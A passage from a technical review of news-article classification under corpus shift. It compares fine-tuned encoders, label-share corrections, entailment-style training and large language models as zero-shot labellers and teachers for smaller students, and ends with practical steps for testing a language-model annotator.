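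For bag-of-words models, Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler use of unlabelled text. They subtract each word's average frequency within each corpus, so that "climate" counts for less where every article mentions it. Together with a correction for label shares, this raised the accuracy of logistic regression on unseen issues from 50.8% to 53.2%. The correction alone raised it to 51.5%.

### Using a few hundred new labels

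That correction for label shares is the easiest way to use a small labelled sample. During training, the model receives the label shares of each issue or outlet:

P(label | x) = softmax(log(label shares) + scores(x))

The model then only has to learn how an article's text changes the odds. For a new corpus, the builder puts in that corpus's label shares without retraining. This builds the reweighting formula for label shift into the model. RoBERTa's accuracy on frames rose from 59.9% to 61.3% with shares estimated from 250 labelled articles, and to 62.2% with the exact shares.

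Fine-tuning the same model further on the 250 articles raised accuracy to 68.3%. Further fine-tuning gave RoBERTa its best result on all four of Chen and colleagues' datasets, although the gain on the other three was between one and four points. Since even the exact shares added only 2.3 points on frames, most of the 8.4-point gain must have another source. The model presumably learned from the labelled articles how each frame is worded in news about a new issue.

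You can't tell from accuracy which frames improved. A random sample of 250 French articles would contain about 23 from the economy desk, and one of the same size from misinfo-general would contain one or two pieces of satire. To improve performance on a rare label, the builder should label extra articles for which the old classifier gives that label a high score, then correct for the change in label shares. Articles used for fine-tuning cannot also be used for testing.

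Fine-tuning can also handle annotation shift, since the new labels follow the new rule. *Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this with fewer labels. The method pairs each labelled text with one yes-or-no statement per possible label. For an article about a strike that used to count as economy, the classifier would receive the article with "changed from economy to society", then with "remained economy", and so on. Only the statement with the correct new label gets a "yes". With seven desks, 100 labelled articles become 700 training examples.

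With few labels, F1 rose by up to about 6 points on shopping searches, where the company had revised its labelling guidelines, and by up to about 30 points on a news dataset. The news test simulated a reader who loses interest in world news and begins to follow sport and science, while business stays relevant. Every previously irrelevant article therefore becomes relevant. The 30-point figure needs a caveat because Roychowdhury and colleagues gave the method each article's true old label, which alone is enough to identify every sport and science article as relevant.

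The shopping test is closer to what someone building a classifier faces, because it used the old classifier's predictions as the old labels. The method is most promising when a newspaper reorganises its desks consistently, such as by moving all strike coverage from economy to society. It is less promising if the old classifier often gets the old label wrong, or if editors decide case by case where articles go.

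### Requirements and gains

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the most consistent gains, so it is the best first choice for a builder who can label 250 articles from the new corpus. Without new labels, adding articles from more outlets to the weakest labels is a safer start than adversarial training. The gains in the table come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Requirement | Measured effect | When it fails |
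|---|---|---|---|
| More outlets per label | More labelled articles from other outlets | Gap of about 0.1 instead of 0.5 in Matthews correlation | New outlets resemble none in training |
| Balancing outlets | Outlet names | No detectable change on French desks | Outlet and label are unrelated |
| Removing topics | Time to read topic keywords | Macro-F1 up 1 to 2 points on abuse | A removed topic carries a rare label |
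| Disabling features | Human judges and a small model | Macro-F1 up 7 points on religious web pages | Features mix useful and harmful phrases |
| Adversarial training | Outlet or topic names | Accuracy up 9 points on AllSides, down 40 on frames | Label shares differ |
| Triplet pretraining | Outlet names and outlets with several labels | Accuracy up 15 points on AllSides | Each outlet has one label |
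| Same-story pretraining | Matched reports from outlets of known leaning | Macro-F1 up 4 points on average, about 0 on AllSides | Labels unrelated to ideology |
| Follower descriptions | Social media data on each outlet | Accuracy up 21 points over triplets alone | An article differs from its outlet |
| Group DRO and IRM | Outlet names or other groups | No established gain on unseen outlets | The model fits every training article |
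| DAUD | Users' shares and comments | F1 up about 2 points on unseen subjects | The corpora have no users in common |
| Continued pretraining | Unlabelled text | No average gain with general news | The encoder already knows such text |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled new articles and the old training set | No established gain on news | The corpora barely overlap |
| Label shares as input | New label shares, or about 250 labels to estimate them | Accuracy up 1 to 2 points on frames | Texts within a label change |
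| Further fine-tuning | About 250 new labels | Accuracy up 8 points on frames | Rare labels have too few examples |
| Entailment-style training | A few new labels and the old label | F1 up to 6 points on shopping searches | The old label is often wrong |

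## Using a large language model to assign the labels

A large language model can label an article from a written description of each label. In zero-shot labelling, the prompt contains the descriptions and the article, and the model outputs a label. Few-shot labelling adds a few labelled articles to the prompt.

The model doesn't train on the labelled corpus, so it can't learn that corpus's house styles as shortcuts. This can help when the corpus changes. In Daffara and colleagues' test of frame labels, GPT-4o did much worse than the fine-tuned encoder on American news but better on Brazilian news.

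Annotation shift remains a problem when the prompt defines labels differently from how the corpus uses them. If the prompt defines economy as "business, finance and markets", the model cannot infer from that definition where the coastal paper files a shipyard strike. The model's pretraining data may also include text about the outlet, or even the article itself. In that case, the outlet isn't new to the model, even if it is new to the builder.

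### Seven French desks and three language models

Sobhy gave three language models a one-sentence definition of each desk and tested them on the 2,100 articles from unseen French outlets. Macro-F1 was 0.758 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.771 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.775 for Mistral Small 3.2. The fine-tuned CamemBERT encoder scored 0.799, and its small lead over all three was statistically significant. The table gives recall for each desk.

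| Desk | CamemBERT | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| International | 0.867 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.930 |
| Culture and leisure | 0.827 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Sport | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| Science and technology | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| Society | 0.810 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 |
| Economy | 0.517 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.383 |

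Llama had higher recall than CamemBERT on four of the seven desks but lost the overall lead because of society and economy, where a one-sentence definition is least likely to match newsroom practice. CamemBERT had trained on tens of thousands of filing decisions by other French newsrooms, and some of those newsrooms' habits probably apply at new ones too. Recall may also overstate Llama's accuracy, because a model that files doubtful articles under politics finds more politics articles but mislabels more of the others.

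Adding five or seven labelled examples to the prompt did not help any of the models. Llama's macro-F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.761 with seven examples. Sobhy concludes that a handful of examples cannot convey a newsroom's filing convention. But the examples came from the 13 training outlets, so they could not have shown how the four new outlets file their stories. Seven examples also allow only one per desk. A prompt with thirty borderline articles from a new outlet would be a better test.

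### When the model already knows the outlet

Verhoeven and colleagues first tried Llama-3-8B on misinfo-general. It reached a Matthews correlation of 0.25, while the fine-tuned encoder reached 0.46 on familiar years and 0.33 on other years. They then tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on a subset of about 28,000 articles.

| Model | F1, unreliable | F1, reliable | Matthews correlation |
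|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Both reasoning models did better overall, although Gemini did worse on reliable articles. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that these scores probably overstate how well the models generalise. The models' written reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article, and what the models had already learned about their reliability. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so the models may also have learned how the stories turned out.

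The fine-tuned model also had an advantage, because the random split put articles from the same publishers in both its training and test sets. The comparison therefore doesn't show how either approach would handle a publisher that is new to it.

Another problem is that a language model could score well on Misinfo-general by recognising the outlet and recalling its rating, which the builder could look up instead. The dataset takes its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a public website. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which covers only eight outlets, reports that models trained on images and text associate news outlets with levels of credibility, and that these levels correlate with the site's ratings.

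Telling the model to ignore the outlet may not stop the outlet's name from affecting its labels. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had language models choose between left, centre and right-leaning articles from AllSides. Swapping the outlet names on the articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Instructing the models not to favour any source helped little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Choosing an article is a different task from labelling one, but the result is a good reason to delete outlet names from the text before labelling.

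### Propaganda techniques

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six propaganda techniques in news articles. GPT-4 had the highest macro-F1 of the three, 0.16, compared with 0.67 for a system based on RoBERTa.

That gap is probably misleading. The RoBERTa system's scores look like results from the SemEval-2020 competition's technique task, which supplied the passages, whereas the language models had to find them. Jose and Greenstadt's other baseline, an early fine-tuned encoder built on BERT, also had to find the passages and scored 0.14, about the same as GPT-4.

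In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) prompted and fine-tuned the same model, Mistral Small 3.2, which makes the comparison cleaner. They used the competition corpus and a new corpus of 1,266 Indian news articles with 20 techniques. The scores are average F1, with partial credit for overlapping passages.

| Mistral Small 3.2 | Indian news | Competition corpus |
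|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| One example | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| Two examples | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| Automatically optimised prompt (GEPA) | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

The optimised prompt nearly matched fine-tuning on the competition corpus but was far behind it on Indian news, where going from one example to two halved the model's score. A prompt developed on one corpus therefore may not work as well on another.

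These low scores are easier to interpret alongside the agreement between human experts. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, measured agreement on both the passage and the technique, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best of six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.16 against the expert labels, while the experts scored 0.31 against one another before they discussed their differences. The models often marked a relevant passage but gave it the wrong technique.

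One model can also mark too many instances while another marks too few. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.78, while a Claude Opus model had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.41. Dividing recall by precision shows that Gemini marked about 45% too many instances and Claude about 35% too few. A researcher who switched from Gemini to Claude halfway through a study would find less than half as much propaganda after the switch, even if the news had not changed.

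Such errors can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined 37 annotation tasks and estimated how often labels from a language model would lead a researcher to a wrong statistical conclusion. The risk was 31% for the best models with 70 billion parameters and 50% for models with 1 billion. In 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, the labels reversed the direction of an effect.

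### Small models that need no examples

Some papers use "zero-shot" to describe models much smaller than large language models. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (November 2026), Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model receives a news sentence with the statements "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased", and the statement that follows more strongly from the sentence becomes the label.

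The main test used BABE, a set of 3,700 sentences from American news that experts had labelled as biased or not. Fahs and colleagues then applied the same models to BASIL without further training. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | BABE, zero-shot | BABE, fine-tuned | BASIL, zero-shot | BASIL, fine-tuned on BABE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| DistilBERT | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
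| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning gave better results in every comparison, even though the zero-shot RoBERTa was a larger version of the model. The fine-tuned models scored 15 to 21 points lower on BASIL, partly because BASIL also counts a one-sided selection of facts as bias. Fahs and colleagues tested only one wording of the statements and no model that follows written instructions, so their result is evidence against this zero-shot method but not against prompting a large language model.

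Fine-tuning can make small models much better at using unfamiliar label lists. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on four news corpora with different labels, then tested it on unseen corpora. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69% on AG News and from 13% to 53% on MN-DS, another news corpus. If the builder has several labelled news corpora but none with the right labels, a small model fine-tuned on them is a better starting point than one that has not been fine-tuned.

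### Results from newer models

The models in the French test are much weaker than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so their scores don't show what language models can now do. Tests of more recent models give mixed results.

*ProBel* (2026) tested whether models could tell propaganda from other text. In English, macro-F1 was 0.657 for GPT-5, 0.673 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.735 for a fine-tuned model. In Arabic, the scores were 0.646, 0.505 and 0.763. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 0.683 in English without task-specific training, slightly more than GPT-5. This suggests that the main difficulty was matching the corpus's criteria for propaganda rather than understanding the text.

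*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) compares classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, an old public collection of internet discussion posts on 20 topics. Qwen3.6-27B was 71.8% accurate without examples and 73.8% accurate with five. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method, reached 71.2%, a fine-tuned DistilBERT 67.2%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B 66.4%. The best result, 76.3%, came from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. The large models labelled only 500 posts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. These models may also have seen the posts in pretraining.

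The most recent models did better in *NEPSEE* (2026), a test of positive, negative and neutral sentiment in Nepali sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in October 2026, but it was about equal to the fine-tuned encoder NepBERTa, with a difference of 0.019 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.051). Claude had no labelled examples, but it labelled sentences in batches of 40 to 60, so its answer for one sentence could have depended on the others.

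Two models can have equal or similar overall scores even when one of them does poorly on a particular label. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuned encoders beat every zero-shot model at classifying Reddit users' responses to misinformation, and most of their advantage came from one label, "belief".

None of these studies tested a current model on fine-grained labels at unseen news outlets. A stronger model may well outperform CamemBERT on the French desks, especially if its prompt explains the outlets' filing habits. But no model can apply an arbitrary filing rule unless the rule appears in the article or the prompt, or the model learned it in pretraining.

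### A language model as the annotator

Labelling every article with a language model can be slow. Llama-3-8B took about 70 hours to label misinfo-general on one GPU, while each fine-tuned encoder took about 12.5 hours to train and test. A common compromise is to have a language model (the teacher) label a few thousand articles and then train a small encoder (the student) on those labels.

In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) used GPT-4o to label 29,000 articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian with the 17 top-level IPTC topics. The labelling took about six hours and cost about 230 euros, or less than one cent per article. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on up to 20,000 of these articles and tested it on 1,129 articles that a person had labelled. Sobhy later tried the resulting classifier on French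 news.

GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.731. The student model scored within one point of that when trained on 15,000 articles and within four points when trained on 1,000. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 between two human annotators, and 0.69 and 0.75 between GPT-4o and each of them, so by this measure GPT-4o was as good an annotator as a second person.

Kuzman and Ljubešić chose nearly equal numbers of test articles for each label that GPT-4o had assigned, and removed 70 articles that had no clear topic or were otherwise unsuitable. The scores may therefore be different on a natural sample of news.

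Agreement also varied widely between labels. It was above 0.90 for sport and weather but averaged 0.43 for "economy, business and finance". The student's F1 was 0.94 for weather, which made up less than 1% of its training articles, and about 0.6 for economy. The student often labelled articles about sales of technology products as science, and articles about electricity infrastructure as environment. More training articles labelled by GPT-4o would probably not have fixed this, because people and GPT-4o also disagreed about which articles belong under economy.

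GPT-4o was more consistent than the human annotator. When each labelled the same articles twice, alpha between the two rounds was 0.93 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for the person. Consistency is useful for repeating a study, but the labels can still be wrong if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Random errors in training labels do limited damage. If a teacher mislabels one in ten strike articles at random, the other 90% of the labels are still correct, and the student learns to predict the correct label. But the student learns to predict the wrong label if the teacher mislabels every strike article.

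Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this as a sum of two errors. With P for the true probability of each label given the text, S for the teacher's probability and M for the student's, the student's expected error is approximately

KL(P ‖ S) + E[KL(S ‖ M)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. E is an average over possible training sets. The first term depends only on the teacher, so adding training articles can't reduce it. The second term shrinks as the student gets more training articles.

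They tested this by training RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from two small language models. The table gives macro-F1.

| Source of training labels | Film reviews | Product categories | Political manifestos | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.938 | 0.962 | 0.794 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.933 | 0.666 | 0.419 | 0.652 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.606 | 0.565 |

The teacher's errors hardly mattered for film reviews, which needed only two labels. They mattered much more for manifestos and tweets, where both teacher and student did worst on the rare labels. On tweets, the larger teacher produced the worse student. Students trained on a teacher's labels were also less stable than those trained on human labels. On manifestos, 30% of predictions stayed the same across five training runs with labels from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 82% with human labels.

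These teachers were far weaker than GPT-4o, so the size of the losses may not apply to the IPTC classifier. But Kuzman and Ljubešić did not train a student on human labels, so their results don't show how much human labels would have improved the classifier.

CamemBERT may have learned some of GPT-OSS-120B's labeling errors from the French corpus. GPT-OSS-120B supplied 27% of the economy labels in that corpus, and it found only 46% of economy articles at the unseen outlets. CamemBERT found more economy articles when trained without those labels, though that gain may be noise.

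Lu and Smith tried two ways of correcting the 7B teacher's labels. Replacing its least certain labels with human ones raised macro-F1 on manifestos only from 0.606 to 0.625. Prompting the teacher several times with different examples, and using human labels wherever its answer changed, raised the score to 0.780. The second method works well when the teacher's answers vary on difficult texts, but it misses errors that the teacher makes every time. To find those errors, a person has to check a sample of the teacher's confident labels that includes extra articles from the rare and disputed categories.

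### Testing a language model on the new corpus

The builder needs labelled articles from the new corpus for this test, ideally about 100 per label from many outlets. The builder can use the same sample to test a fine-tuned encoder, so that both models are judged on the same articles and by the same labelling rule.

1. **Write the rules into the prompt.** The prompt should include the codebook's borderline cases as well as its definitions. In a test on finding errors in computer-written text, Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, and F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Five examples raised Llama's score to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek's to 0.21, so the builder should test examples before relying on them.

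2. **Mask the outlet.** Delete outlet names, bylines, web addresses and standard footers, then label each article with its real outlet name, with no name and with another outlet's name. If labels change when only the name changes, the model is using the name. The model may still recognise the outlet from its style, so it is worth asking it to guess the outlet of each masked article.

3. **Use recent articles.** Choose articles published after the model's training data ends, and turn off web search. Compare the results with those on older articles from the same outlets. Because the news itself also changes, a drop is better evidence of memorised stories if the encoder's score stays steady. New dates don't remove what the model has learned about an old outlet, so this step can't replace masking. Kuzman and Ljubešić share their test set only on request, to keep it out of future training data.

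4. **Vary the prompt.** Try several wordings and shuffle the order of the labels, which can affect the answer, as Maheshwari and Raina note. Choose the wording on one set of articles and report its score on another. Jose and Greenstadt tried up to six wordings per method and reported the best, which can make a score look higher than it would be on new articles.

5. **Report every label.** Give precision and recall for each label, the range across prompts, and the number of replies that contain no valid label. *NEPSEE* counted such replies as errors, and they made up between 0.6% and 3.3% of answers, depending on the model. Dropping them would hide the articles that the model found hardest.

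6. **Record the model version.** Keep the exact model name, date, settings and prompt, and label one article per request so that other articles can't influence the answer. When Sobhy came to test prompts with examples, the provider no longer offered Mistral Small 3.2, and a newer Mistral model had to take its place. The two had almost the same macro-F1 without examples, but a project that counts articles over several years should rerun the labelled sample after every change of model and compare the results for each label.
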